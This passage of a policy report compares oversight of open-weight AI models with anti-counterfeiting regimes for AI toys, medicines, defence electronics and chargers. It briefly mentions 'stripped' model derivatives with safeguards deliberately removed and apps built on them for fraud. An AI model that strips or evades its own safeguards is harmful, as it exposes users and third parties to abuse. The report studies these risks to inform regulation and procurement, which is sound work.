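This power has limits even for hosted models. OpenAI's suspension could not stop the match-lighting instructions, which came from Mistral's model, and FoloToy could switch model suppliers without altering the bear. The developer also has to know who its customer is. A toymaker that bought access through one of the undisclosed resellers would not appear under its own name, and OpenAI's uncertainty about Alilo suggests that tracing a toy to an account can be slow.

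If a toymaker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the original developer cannot cut off access by closing an account, but the toymaker can still correct the toy or switch it off, and a regulator can order it to. If the model is stored inside the toy, even the toymaker may be unable to change it after the sale. A model with a billion weights, compressed to 4.25 bits each, takes up only about half a gigabyte. It would be far less capable than GPT-4o, but it could still tell a child where to find knives. The toymaker could also start from a stripped derivative, perhaps without realizing it if a repackager had labelled the file badly. These scenarios are still hypothetical for the toys PIRG was able to test in 2025, all of which used an internet connection and a commercial model.

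An offline toy does protect privacy, because it never sends anyone a recording of a child's voice. By contrast, Curio names four technology companies that may collect or keep personal information about the children who use its toys, and Miko's policy allows sharing with partners it doesn't name. Parents who worry most about privacy would therefore have good reason to choose offline toys, which are the hardest kind to repair.

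New York's ban may or may not cover a chatbot stored inside a toy. The governor's office says the law applies to toys with "embedded or integrated AI chatbots", which would include a doll with a model stored inside it. But the examples it gives are toys that "use the internet to hold conversations with kids", which such a doll would not need to do. Courts will follow the statute rather than the announcement. If they read the statute as narrowly as those examples, a toymaker could escape the ban by moving the chatbot from a server, which someone can shut down, into the toy.

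## Falsified medicines and the tracking of every pack

Unlike talking toys, medicines need a regulator's approval before anyone may sell them. In the European Union, pharmacists must also scan nearly every pack of prescription medicine before they hand it over. The scan shows whether the manufacturer issued the code on the pack and whether anyone has already used that code. How much the scan protects a patient depends on what is wrong with the medicine and where the patient gets it.

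### How common bad medicines are

According to WHO's *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024), at least one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or falsified, and countries spend an estimated $30.5 billion a year on such products. Both figures come from a single 2017 study.

For that study, WHO's *A study on the public health and socioeconomic impact* (2017), researchers combined 100 papers covering 48,218 samples from 88 countries. Of the 48,040 samples from low- and middle-income countries, 5,072 failed a quality test, or about 10.56%. The researchers then multiplied this rate by those countries' total spending on medicines:

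$288.5 billion × 10.56% ≈ $30.5 billion

This assumes that medicines of every kind and price fail equally often, but 64.5% of the samples were antimalarials, antibiotics and other anti-infectives, which tend to be cheap. WHO added the caveat "if this is even approximately correct" and described the study in its summary as an advocacy document.

The failure rate is also uncertain. Only 23% of the samples were chosen at random, and investigators chose the rest using their own judgement. The random samples failed more often, at 19.5% compared with 7.8%, even though investigators using their judgement can go to the shops where they expect trouble, which should raise the failure rate. WHO could not explain the difference. The result also depended heavily on the equipment, with 15.6% of samples failing when laboratories used a precise chemical method and only 5.0% when testers used a portable kit.

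Later surveys have found failure rates both above and below one in ten. Rusatira, Dorado Novoa and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly one in five essential medicines fail quality standards in Africa*, pooled 123 studies of antimalarials and medicines for mothers and children, and estimated that 17.9% failed. Pisani, Rahmawati and colleagues (2024), in *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines*, tested 1,274 samples of five medicines in Indonesia. Of these, 8.2% failed, but the rate fell to 4.4% when the researchers weighted each brand by its sales to correct for having bought too many of the brands that few patients take. If other surveys have the same bias, the true global figure could be well below one in ten, so the "at least" in WHO's current wording is hard to justify.

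For pack tracking, the split between substandard and falsified medicines matters more than the total. Rusatira and colleagues estimated that 12.8% of the African medicines were substandard and only 1.2% falsified. Tracking codes do nothing about substandard medicines, because a factory that puts too little active ingredient in its own tablets will still print valid codes on the boxes. The 1.2% may be too low, since the researchers counted samples described only as "poor quality" as substandard. Laboratory tests can also miss falsified medicines. Every Indonesian sample contained the right ingredient, but when manufacturers checked batch numbers, expiry dates and prices for 578 samples, they identified 21 as falsified. A tracking system could expose some fakes like these.

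Only 178 of the samples in WHO's study came from rich countries, too few to show how common bad medicines are in the places that now track every pack. The study also excluded papers whose samples all came from the internet, where a forger would sell to avoid having packs scanned.

### How the code on a pack works

Serialisation means giving every pack its own number. In the EU it involves five steps, most of which appear in *EU Hub Alerts and Compliance Risk* by rfxcel, a company that sells tracking software.

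1. The manufacturer prints a square barcode on each pack. It contains the product code, the batch number, the expiry date and a serial number that no other pack of that product has. EU rules require these numbers to be random enough that a forger has less than a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a valid one.
2. The manufacturer seals the pack so that opening it leaves visible damage. Otherwise, someone could put different tablets in a box with a valid code.
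3. The manufacturer uploads the codes to a European database, which passes them on to national ones.
4. A pharmacist scans the pack. The software looks for an active code with the same details and raises an alert if it doesn't find one.
5. When the pharmacist dispenses the medicine, the system cancels the code. If another pack with the same code turns up later, the scan raises an alert.

Anyone with a phone can photograph the barcode. The protection comes mostly from the last step, because a copied code is of little use once a pharmacist has cancelled it.

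Suppose a forger copies the code from one genuine pack onto 100 fakes. If licensed pharmacies scan all 101 packs, the first one passes and the other 100 raise alerts. At most one fake gets through, although the genuine pack will probably be among those the pharmacists reject. If the forger sells the fakes on an unlicensed website instead, nobody scans them and all 100 reach buyers.

| What the forger does | Most fakes that can reach patients | Alerts |
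|---|---|---|
| Sells all 100 through pharmacies before the genuine pack is sold | 1 | 100 |
| Sells all 100 through pharmacies after the genuine pack is sold | 0 | 100 |
| Sells 10 through pharmacies, before the genuine pack is sold, and 90 on a website | 91 | 10 |
| Sells all 100 on a website | 100 | 0 |
| Copies 100 codes from unsold packs and sells one fake with each through pharmacies | 100 | 100 |

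In the last case, the forger needs access to 100 undispensed genuine packs, perhaps through a dishonest wholesaler. Pharmacists would still get 100 alerts, but from the genuine packs, after patients had taken the fakes. All these figures also assume that pharmacists refuse to dispense any pack that raises an alert, but for some years they were often not required to refuse.

### Europe checks the sale, America the chain of owners

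The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive has applied to packs since February 2019. It concentrates on the two ends of the supply chain, where the manufacturer enters each pack's code and the pharmacist cancels it. Wholesalers have to scan packs only in riskier situations, such as when they buy from a company that the manufacturer has not appointed as a distributor.

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires each company that resells a medicine to give the buyer a record of the transaction, so that investigators can follow a package from the manufacturer to the pharmacy. According to *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*, by the drug wholesaler Morris & Dickson, pharmacies must exchange these records electronically, trace individual packages, verify suspect products and answer other companies' requests for verification. They don't have to check every pack against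 a database when they sell it.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check | Pharmacist scans each pack | Buyer receives an electronic record of the sale |
| Code cancelled on dispensing | Yes | No |
| Main strength | Stops a reused code at the counter | Helps investigators find where a fake came in |
| Latest gap | Italy connected only in 2026 | Small pharmacies are exempt until November 2027 |

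The American deadlines have moved several times. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ended its general exemptions in 2025, on 27 May for manufacturers, 27 August for wholesalers and 27 November for larger pharmacies. It had planned to end the exemption for small pharmacies in November 2026, but FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* now extends it to 27 November 2027 while the agency studies how these pharmacies would cope. A pharmacy qualifies if the company that owns it has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians.

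Small pharmacies have a fair point. The trade publication Pharmaceutical Commerce notes that they have fewer resources to build or buy the systems. But a chain of records is unreliable if the last record is missing, and for these pharmacies it will be missing until 14 years after Congress passed the law.

### Why most alerts are false

A genuine pack can fail a scan because the manufacturer forgot to upload its batch, the scanner misread the code, or a pharmacist cancelled the pack twice. When the EU system started in 2019, the false alert rate was 3%, according to RAPS, a society for specialists in medical regulation. The organisations running the system wanted that rate cut at least a hundredfold before regulators ended the trial period. Until then, they advised pharmacists to dispense packs that raised these alerts, because refusing them all could have caused shortages of up to 2,000 products.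 A falsified pack could therefore have raised an alert and still reached a patient.

*EMVO and EMVS Update*, a set of slides by Queirós from the body that runs the European database, puts the rate of all alerts, true and false, at 0.08% in December 2025, or one in 1,250. That is 56% lower than in January 2023, but still above the 0.03% that a hundredfold reduction from 3% would have achieved. Finland has shown that much lower rates are possible. Its verification organisation, FiMVO, reports about one alert per 10,000 checks in 2025.

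The system handles around 14 billion transactions a year. If the December rate applied to all of them, there would be roughly 11 million alerts a year:

14,000,000,000 × 0.08% = 11,200,000

Nobody knows how many of those alerts involve a falsified medicine. According to a report reproduced by EU Monitor, countries have no standard procedure for confirming a falsification and no central file of cases. rfxcel attributes most alerts to operational problems, so the share that involve falsified medicines is presumably tiny. Hugging Face would also struggle to tell which alerts were real if it tested every model on its site.

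False alerts make patients wait. Since the end of May 2022, Irish pharmacists have not been allowed to dispense a pack that raises an alert until someone has resolved the cause, according to a digest by the software company TraceLink. The rule is annoying when the cause is a faulty scanner, but an alert that pharmacists could ignore wouldn't stop many fakes.

There is some evidence that the European system works. *Report on Trends in the Falsification of Medicines* concludes that it has become harder to get illegal medicines into the legal supply chain, so they remain in the illegal one. It also cautions that the effect is hard to assess because the system was not fully implemented, with some pharmacies not yet connected. Even if the conclusion is right, the system benefits people who use licensed pharmacies and may not help people who buy elsewhere.

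### Fake Ozempic with genuine codes

In October 2023, fake pens of Ozempic, a diabetes medicine that many people also use to lose weight, turned up at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. The pens had German labels and came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany. The European Medicines Agency reported that the forgers had used batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs. When someone scanned the fakes, the serial numbers came up as inactive.

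The genuine packs had presumably already gone to patients, as in the second row of the table of forgeries. EMA had no evidence that a legal pharmacy had dispensed any of the pens. MHRA's *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023) stated that the regulator had accounted for every affected pen and that none had reached a British patient.

A laboratory in Karlsruhe found that suspected fake Ozempic pens contained insulin instead of semaglutide, the active ingredient, according to *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* (2023) from EDQM, the European body that coordinates medicine testing. Someone who injected this insulin could have gone into a coma from low blood sugar.

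The codes exposed the fake pens, but only after licensed wholesalers had bought and resold them across borders. The German and Austrian authorities formally cited the wholesalers in their countries for failing to follow required procedures, including security measures. A scan earlier in the supply chain would have exposed the fakes sooner, but wholesalers do not have to scan every pack they handle.

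### HIV medicines with forged histories

In a much worse American case, Gilead (2021) warned in August 2021 that unauthorised distributors had sold pharmacies tampered bottles of its HIV medicines Biktarvy and Descovy. The bottles were genuine, but someone had put the wrong tablets inside and added a counterfeit foil seal or label.

Gilead sued the distributors and, with US marshals and local police, seized thousands of bottles at 17 locations in eight states. Gilead (2022) reported that the defendants had sold 85,247 bottles to pharmacies over two years, all with forged supply-chain papers. Many of the bottles contained the medicine named on the label. Suppliers had bought them back from patients, often poor people who were homeless or had drug problems, and then made up a legitimate-looking supply history for the bottles.

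Under WHO's definition, these bottles were falsified whatever they contained, because their paperwork misrepresented their source. This mattered to patients because nobody knew how the bottles had been stored or what was in them. One supplier shipped bottles in boxes taken from the rubbish, and once used a diaper box.

One of the wholesalers was Safe Chain Solutions, a Maryland company. The Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced* reports that between April 2020 and September 2021 its owners bought more than 28,000 black-market bottles for over $92.8 million. Even at a steep discount, they paid roughly $3,300 a bottle, and prices that high largely explain the crime. One patient took what he thought was his HIV medicine, but the bottle contained an antipsychotic, and he was unconscious for 24 hours.

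Pharmacies told the company at least a dozen times that bottles contained the wrong drug, and its own director of compliance repeatedly raised concerns, according to the Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*. The company settled with Gilead for $2.7 million in February 2024, according to *Fake HIV medication reached U.S. pharmacies—and patients* by the Partnership for Safe Medicines, a campaign group. In March 2026 a court sentenced the company's two owners to 18 and 20 years in prison. The Partnership lists the case as under appeal.

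The European system would probably have caught most of these bottles. A pharmacist would have cancelled each bottle's code when first dispensing the medicine, so a second pharmacist who scanned it would have got an alert. In the American system, checking the serial number with the manufacturer would not be enough, because Gilead did make the bottle and the number is valid. Someone would have to trace the package and notice that another pharmacy had already bought it. The electronic records now required make this much easier than it was with the forged papers of 2020, provided that the pharmacy has the system and someone checks the records.

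The two cases also differ in what regulators could do afterwards. The American wholesalers had premises, bank accounts and customers' complaints on file, so prosecutors could build a case against named people. The sentences came four and a half years after the last sale, which is slow, but they are severe enough that they might deter other wholesalers.

### Weight-loss drugs that nobody approved

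Not every unofficial copy of a medicine is a fake. Pharmacists have always compounded, or mixed, some medicines themselves, for instance to make a liquid for a child who cannot swallow tablets. The FDA does not evaluate compounded medicines for safety, effectiveness or quality before patients get them.

American law normally bars pharmacies from regularly making what are essentially copies of an approved medicine that patients can buy, but the restriction does not apply while the medicine is officially in shortage. Semaglutide, sold by Novo Nordisk as Ozempic and Wegovy, went into shortage in 2022, as did Eli Lilly's tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Compounders began supplying their own versions on a large scale, often through websites that connect customers with a doctor. FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February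 2025, and gave compounders short periods to wind down.

The market for compounded weight-loss drugs was still growing in October 2026, according to *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?* (Semuels, 2026). Much of the argument is now about an exception for patients who need something different from the approved product. A pharmacy can change the dose or add an ingredient and call the result personalised. *The Vitamin Alibi* (Pitts, 2026) accuses compounders of adding a vitamin to a copy to disguise evasion of the rules as individual care. *I'm an obesity expert and can't wait for the compounding craze to stop* (Saremi, 2026) argues that if a doctor cannot name the medical reason for a copy, the doctor does not have one.

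In September 2025, FDA began stopping imports of the active ingredients in GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, which imitate a gut hormone of that name, unless they came from makers on an approved list. FDA (2026) updated its page of concerns about unapproved weight-loss drugs in June. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports that the agency warned a major compounding pharmacy that it broke federal law by making copies of the drugs in "inordinate amounts". *FDA puts former Rancho Santa Fe pharmacist on notice* (Grabish, 2026) reports that a former pharmacist in California agreed to stop selling unapproved injections online after a similar warning. Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly have sued compounders and telehealth companies, often over their advertising, and have cut their own prices for people who pay without insurance.

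Compounders and their supporters claim that compounding improves access, lowers prices and helps patients who need an individual version. *'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) sets out these claims alongside experts' objections. The price argument is the most persuasive, because a patient who cannot afford the approved drug may otherwise go without or buy from somewhere worse. Individual need is a good reason for some patients, such as someone allergic to an ingredient in the approved version, but it is a much less believable explanation for a mass market.

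The case against compounded semaglutide concerns dosing as well as the quality of the ingredient. In July 2024, FDA reported that patients had injected five to 20 times the intended dose, and that some had needed hospital treatment. Many had measured the drug themselves from a vial with a syringe. The approved pens deliver a set dose, which makes this mistake difficult. FDA's approval of Ozempic covers the drug together with its pen and instructions, so it is little evidence of how safely people will use the same drug from a vial.

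This resembles the position of an openly labelled derivative of an AI model. The starting material is familiar, the person who changed it discloses the change, and nobody has evaluated the result. But the parallel suits ordinary adaptations and compressed copies better than stripped derivatives. Compounders say their product does the same job as the original, whereas someone who strips a model removes a safeguard on purpose.

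Regulators can also control compounders much more easily than the makers of stripped derivatives. A compounding pharmacy has a licence and an address, and its patients need a doctor's prescription. The pharmacy also needs a steady supply of an ingredient that customs officers can stop at a port. The maker of a stripped derivative needs one copy of a public file and can publish the result under an invented name.

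American law exempts properly compounded drugs from its tracking rules, so there is no manufacturer's code to verify. A code would be of little use anyway, because the patient already knows the vial did not come from Novo Nordisk.

### Who scans, and who wants the answer

Scanning works where sellers have a licence they could lose. A pharmacist who dispenses suspicious packs risks their career, and inspectors can easily find the pharmacy, whereas an illegal website can reopen under another name. WHO notes that substandard and falsified products are often sold online or in informal markets, so some of the places where patients most need scanning have the least of it.

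The scan also has to be compulsory. Nearly every pack in a European pharmacy is genuine and nearly every alert is false, so a busy pharmacist has little reason to scan anything voluntarily. Programmers who download AI models have little reason to check them either, and Nguyen, Le and Babar found no sign that they do.

The third condition is that the buyer wants the genuine item. Someone with diabetes gains nothing from a fake pen and is willing to wait while the pharmacist checks. Buyers of compounded semaglutide have knowingly chosen something else. A digital signature on a model file would be better than a printed barcode in one respect, since a forger can copy a barcode onto another box but a signature stops matching when anyone alters the file. But someone looking for a stripped model wants an altered file and would learn nothing from the missing signature.

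App builders who want the official release are in much the same position as the diabetic patient, and so are their customers, who cannot inspect the model and depend on someone else to do it. A check could be worth having for them, but only if a hub or an app store ran it every time and refused any file that failed.

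## Counterfeit electronic parts and chargers

European pharmacists scan medicines because the law requires it. Large American defence contractors have an additional reason to check the chips they buy, because a 2011 law generally makes them pay to replace counterfeits. They also have engineers and laboratories to test them, whereas someone who buys a phone charger online usually has to trust a mark printed on the plastic.

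### How a used chip becomes a new one

The defence industry uses "counterfeit" for used parts made to look new as well as outright fakes, according to *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012), the Senate Armed Services Committee's record of a November 2011 hearing. Both fit the World Health Organization's term "falsified", because their markings misrepresent what they are.

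Much of the raw material is electronic waste that the United States and other countries ship to China. Workers take the equipment apart by hand, and sometimes wash the chips in dirty river water and dry them on the pavement. They sand off the part numbers and other markings, and may recoat the tops to hide the scratches (known as black topping). Then they print new markings that make the chips look unused, faster or better able to withstand extreme temperatures. *Counterfeit Semiconductors* (Toohey, 2011), testimony on behalf of the American chip industry, also describes open fires and acid washes.

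Relabelled chips often work, at least for a while, so a contractor that only switches on the finished equipment will miss many of them. The chip maker Xilinx told the committee that nobody can reliably predict how much life such a chip has left or what damage its circuits have suffered.

The armed forces are especially exposed to counterfeit parts because they keep equipment for decades. If a 20-year-old system needs a chip that the original manufacturer no longer makes, the buyer may have to buy it from an independent dealer.

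### The Senate inquiry and the test purchases

The committee's staff asked a number of large contractors and testing companies which suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. The companies reported about 1,800 cases involving more than a million parts, according to Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012). The staff traced about 100 of the cases through the supply chain. More than 70% of those led to China, and most of the rest led to places known for reselling Chinese parts. The counterfeits were suspected rather than confirmed, and the total excludes any that the companies missed.

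One batch of transistors ended up in the night-vision and targeting units of Navy helicopters. A company in Shenzhen had sold them to a British distributor, which sold them to a company in California, which sold them to one in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts company got rid of them as scrap, mixed in with 72 pounds of surplus stock, and they went to a firm that recycled and distributed electronics. That firm sold them as new to a subcontractor in Texas because they seemed to be in their original packaging. The subcontractor supplied filters containing the transistors to Raytheon, which built the filters into the units. Raytheon learned of the problem only when the committee's investigators told it.

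Companies that found counterfeits could be slow to tell their customers. In December 2009, a part fell out of its socket in the ice detector of a P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft built by Boeing. The detector's manufacturer, BAE Systems, found that parts from the same lot were used and that someone had probably sanded and re-marked them. Some were different sizes. BAE warned Boeing in January 2010, but Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 2011, after the committee had asked about it.

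The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, invented a company to buy parts and joined two online trading platforms, neither of which contacted the company's references. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes 16 purchases. Seven were for rare or obsolete parts, and five were for parts with date codes later than the last date of manufacture. A laboratory judged all 12 to be suspected counterfeits. For the other four, GAO ordered part numbers that did not exist, and sellers still supplied parts.

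GAO took the cheapest offers from sellers it had not vetted, so the purchases show what can happen to a careless buyer. GAO warned against using them to estimate a general rate of counterfeiting. The laboratory results also show how much checking a careful buyer has to do. All seven rare parts passed a solderability test, and six had the right dimensions. But all seven failed visual inspection by a trained inspector, and on one, a solvent uncovered traces of a different manufacturer's name and part number.

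### Making the contractor pay

In September 2010, the Missile Defense Agency learned that the mission computers for one of its missile systems contained suspected counterfeit memory chips. The repair cost taxpayers nearly $2.7 million. Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted contractors to bear such costs under any type of contract.

Under section 818 of the annual defence law, enacted in December 2011, contractors may not charge the government for counterfeit parts or for the work of replacing them. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), which explains how the Defense Department put the section into practice, describes the exception. A contractor could recover the cost only if the department had approved its system for detecting counterfeits, the government had supplied the part, and the contractor had reported the problem within 60 days.

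The other measures help contractors avoid these costs. Contractors are supposed to buy from the original manufacturer or its authorised dealers if they can. The Department of Defense's *Detection and Avoidance of Counterfeit Parts* describes a later rule that requires them to use trusted suppliers except in limited circumstances. Industry standards set out how risky each kind of source is and what a buyer should do about it. A contractor that has to use an independent distributor should test the parts more thoroughly, depending on the supplier's record and how much harm a failure would cause. It must also report suspected counterfeits to GIDEP, a shared database, so that other companies can check their own stocks.

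These duties fall on contractors large enough to come under federal cost accounting standards, which generally means at least $50 million in government contracts. They must also impose the requirements for detecting and avoiding counterfeits on their subcontractors. But a smaller company that deals directly with the department has none of these duties. That is a large gap, because the Defense Logistics Agency buys about 90% of the military's repair parts and most of its suppliers fall below the threshold.

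The Department of Defense is now rewriting its purchasing regulations. Its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* replaces the text of the department's quality rules until the department withdraws the new version or makes it permanent.

### What happened to the number of counterfeits

Companies and agencies sent GIDEP just over 250 reports of suspected counterfeits in 2011, about 125 in 2012, and around 50 or fewer in each of the next three years, according to Defense News (2016). Agencies and contractors told GAO that they were finding fewer counterfeits, partly because they had become stricter about which independent distributors they used. This made sense because independent distributors made up 88% of the suppliers named in the reports.

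But the drop exaggerates the improvement. The 2011 count was high partly because attention from Congress prompted contractors to search old stock, and a temporary amnesty let companies report a part without naming its supplier. In later years, many suspected counterfeits never reached the database. The Defense Logistics Agency filed only nine reports in five years. It preferred to wait for a criminal investigation to confirm that a part was counterfeit, which could take five to seven years. In a separate Navy system, GAO found 268 reports labelled as suspected counterfeits, only ten of which had clearly reached GIDEP.

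GAO also compared GIDEP with a private database run by the company ERAI. From 2011 to 2015, ERAI received more than 4,000 reports, compared with GIDEP's 526. ERAI also covers commercial electronics, and GAO did not check its data, but ERAI lets people report anonymously. Contractors told GAO they feared that a supplier would sue them if a part they had reported turned out to be genuine. The 2011 law protects companies that make a reasonable effort to check the part first, but some contractors doubted that this protection was enough.

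It is even harder to tell how much of any improvement came from making contractors pay, because the new buying rules, the duty to report to GIDEP and the bad publicity all arrived within a few years of one another. All seven contractors GAO interviewed had systems for catching counterfeits, but at least three had set them up before the rules required it. Liability probably helped, because a contractor that cannot pass on the cost of repairs has more reason to keep counterfeits out. But it could also discourage a contractor from closely checking parts it has already installed, which is a good argument for tying any relief from the cost to prompt reporting.

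### Fake Cisco equipment in military systems

Onur Aksoy sold counterfeit networking equipment through at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon storefronts and at least ten on eBay. According to the Department of Justice's *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking* (2024), the devices were typically older, cheaper models, some of them discarded. Counterfeiters in China modified them to look like new, more expensive Cisco products, using pirated software and fake labels, boxes and documents. The business took in more than $100 million.

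The equipment often malfunctioned or did not work at all. Hospitals and schools bought it, and investigators found it in classified information systems and in systems supporting F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighter jets. The rules did not keep the counterfeits out of these sensitive military systems, but the announcement does not explain how each device got there, so it is unclear whether contractors covered by the 2011 law bought any of them.

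Customs officers seized about 180 shipments bound for Aksoy's companies between 2014 and 2022. Suppliers responded by splitting shipments into smaller parcels, and Aksoy used false delivery addresses and sent customs forged paperwork under the name "Dave Durden". Cisco sent seven letters telling Aksoy to stop, and at least two replies from Aksoy's lawyer included forged documents. Investigators searched the warehouse in July 2021 and seized 1,156 devices. In May 2024 a court sentenced Aksoy to six and a half years in prison, and Aksoy agreed to pay Cisco $100 million.

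The business evidently stayed profitable despite seizures on that scale. A purchasing department that bought only from Cisco's authorised dealers would have avoided Aksoy's storefronts without having to recognise fakes.

### Counterfeit chargers and other consumer goods

A phone charger turns mains electricity, at 100 to 240 volts, into the 5 volts a phone needs. In a badly made one, the mains voltage can reach the phone and the person holding it. UL, a company that tests and certifies products, collected 400 counterfeit Apple chargers from eight countries. UL's *Counterfeit iPhone Adapters* (2016) reports that 397 of them failed a test in which engineers apply a high voltage between the input and output sides and measure how much current gets through. Twelve leaked enough current to kill someone. The main cause was that the manufacturers had not properly separated the two coils of wire inside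 the transformer.

The 99% failure rate comes from chargers that UL already knew were counterfeit and that carried its mark without permission, though it is often repeated as if it described cheap chargers in general. The test shows how dangerous such counterfeits are, but not how many are on sale. UL also earns money from certification and has an interest in the result, though the electrical test is simple enough for another laboratory to repeat.

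GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2018) provides some evidence of how often buyers get counterfeits. The agency's undercover shoppers bought 47 items from third-party sellers on five popular websites, and the brand owners examined them.

| Product | Bought | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Decay cosmetics | 13 | 13 |
| Yeti travel mugs | 9 | 6 |
| UL-certified phone chargers | 10 | 1 |
| Nike Air Jordan shoes | 15 | 0 |
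| Total | 47 | 20 |

The total of 20 depends heavily on what GAO chose to buy, and GAO did not claim that the sample was representative. Even if the ten chargers had been a random sample, one counterfeit among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. GAO also bought an eleventh charger that was advertised as UL-certified but arrived with no UL mark, and left it out of the results because there was no mark to authenticate.

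Apple reported a much worse figure. According to AppleInsider, the company bought well over 100 phones, chargers and cables that sellers offered as genuine through Amazon's fulfilment service, and found almost 90% to be fake. Apple gave that figure in connection with a lawsuit against a seller, and its investigators may have concentrated on suspicious listings. The figure also covers only Apple-branded products, which are a more attractive target for counterfeiters than chargers in general.

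Reading reviews would not have protected buyers. GAO received both genuine and counterfeit goods from sellers with poor ratings and from sellers with ratings of up to 100% positive. GAO also reports that people who bought fakes from street stalls often knew what they were getting, but online sellers now use pictures of the real product and charge close to the real price. Openly labelled stripped models are still like the street-stall fakes, because their users know what they are getting.

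### Tested, self-declared and machine-checked marks

Marks on electronic goods can look equally official while offering very different kinds of assurance.

| Mark | Who vouches for the product | How people fake or bypass it | What a genuine mark proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL mark | An independent testing company | Print a copy of the mark | UL certified this type of product |
| CE mark | Usually the maker | Apply it without doing the required checks | The maker declares that the product meets European rules |
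| Authentication chip | The manufacturer, through an automatic check | Defeat the check or reuse a genuine chip | The item contains a component the manufacturer issued |

A UL mark gives buyers some assurance because UL has tested the charger's design and has no stake in selling it. But anyone can print the mark, so it cannot show that a particular charger came from the factory UL approved. Careless counterfeiters leave out part of the mark, as on the fake charger GAO bought, or misspell the text around it. UL's newer marks include an identifier that buyers can look up in a database. The lookup exposes invented identifiers, but a forger can copy a real one from a genuine product, as the makers of the fake Ozempic pens did with serial numbers.

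The CE mark is easier to misuse. For most electronics sold in the European Union, the manufacturer assesses its own product, applies the mark and takes legal responsibility for the declaration. Some riskier products also need assessment by an outside body. A dishonest manufacturer can put a false CE mark on an untested charger without imitating anyone's certificate. A regulator can still hold the manufacturer to its declaration afterwards, provided the manufacturer exists and the regulator can reach it.

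An authentication chip lets a device check a part so that the buyer doesn't have to judge it. Typically, the device sends the chip a challenge that only a chip with the right secret can answer, and rejects the accessory or component if the answer is wrong. This is much harder to copy than a printed label, but Aksoy's suppliers added components that defeated the hardware check in Cisco's software. Someone can also take a genuine chip from a discarded product and put it in a bad one. Even when nobody has tampered with the check, it shows only where the component came from, not whether the whole product is safe.

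A model card is most like the CE mark, because the developer usually writes it and reports its own tests. Open-weight models have no widely recognised safety mark equivalent to UL's, and a model card is even easier to copy than a label.

### Companies that build on downloaded models

The defence rules are based on the idea that a large purchaser will police its suppliers if it has to pay for their failures. A company that builds a product on a downloaded model has some advantages over a defence contractor in getting the genuine item and verifying it. The official release is usually free and still available, unlike a chip that went out of production 20 years ago. The company can also compare file fingerprints to confirm that it has exactly the file the developer published, which is far cheaper and more certain than examining a chip under an electron microscope.

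The counterpart to an obsolete chip is a compressed version of a model that the developer never published. A company that needs one can compress the model itself or go to a repackager. It would make sense to treat repackagers as contractors treat independent distributors, using them only when necessary and testing what they supply. The tests have to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, because a stripped model can summarise documents and write code well enough to pass a test of whether it works, as a relabelled chip often does.

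Companies often lose nothing when a model in their product does harm, so they have little reason to check where it came from. If a counterfeit memory chip fails in a cockpit display, the screen may go blank and the contractor's customer will notice. An app with a stripped model may work exactly as its users want, even when one of them uses it to defraud a pensioner. FoloToy did lose sales and have an account suspended over what its toy bear said to researchers, but only after a consumer group had bought one and talked to it.

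Making the company liable would correct that, but the company would have trouble putting the same pressure on its suppliers. Contractors can impose conditions on subcontractors that want more orders, but a repackager who gives files away under an invented name has no sales to protect, and models under open licences commonly come without any warranty. The company's main sanction is to stop using that source, which would protect its own customers even if it did not affect the repackager.

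Large customers could create the liability by contract, without waiting for a new law. A hospital group or government department that buys AI software could require its supplier to name the exact model, use the official release or test any altered copy, report faults within 60 days and repair them at its own expense. The supplier would have a financial reason to comply. The requirements would have to be modest, because some contractors told GAO that commercial suppliers might avoid defence work when the cost of the counterfeit rules outweighed the sales. Customers would also need a shared list of bad files. GIDEP's experience suggests that the list should accept anonymous reports but always identify the source of the file.

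Such contracts would mainly affect software sold to businesses and public bodies. Most of the applications that 10a Labs found are small projects and probably have no customer large enough to set conditions. The makers of the malicious applications wanted a model without safeguards, and their users are unlikely to object.

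## Unsafe toys on online marketplaces and who answers for them

A parent buying a rattle online cannot write safety conditions into a contract, as a hospital group can, so the law has to settle who tests the toy and who pays if it is dangerous. This was fairly simple when toys came through importers and shops. On a marketplace, the seller is often a company abroad, outside the jurisdiction of local courts, and the platform that took the order may deny being the seller.

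### Lead paint and the law of 2008

In June 2007, the American company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden railway toys because their paint contained lead, which can damage a child's brain. In August, Mattel recalled almost a million Fisher-Price toys in the United States for the same reason. Factories in China had made the toys in both recalls. Lead paint on toys had been illegal in the United States since 1978, but the law did not require independent testing before a toy went on sale.

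Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008. It lowered the limit for lead in paint from 0.06% to 0.009% and made the industry's voluntary toy standard mandatory. Products for children 12 and under must now pass tests at an independent laboratory accepted by the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The American manufacturer or the importer then issues a certificate listing the rules the product meets. European law is looser on this point, since most toys need only the maker's own CE declaration.

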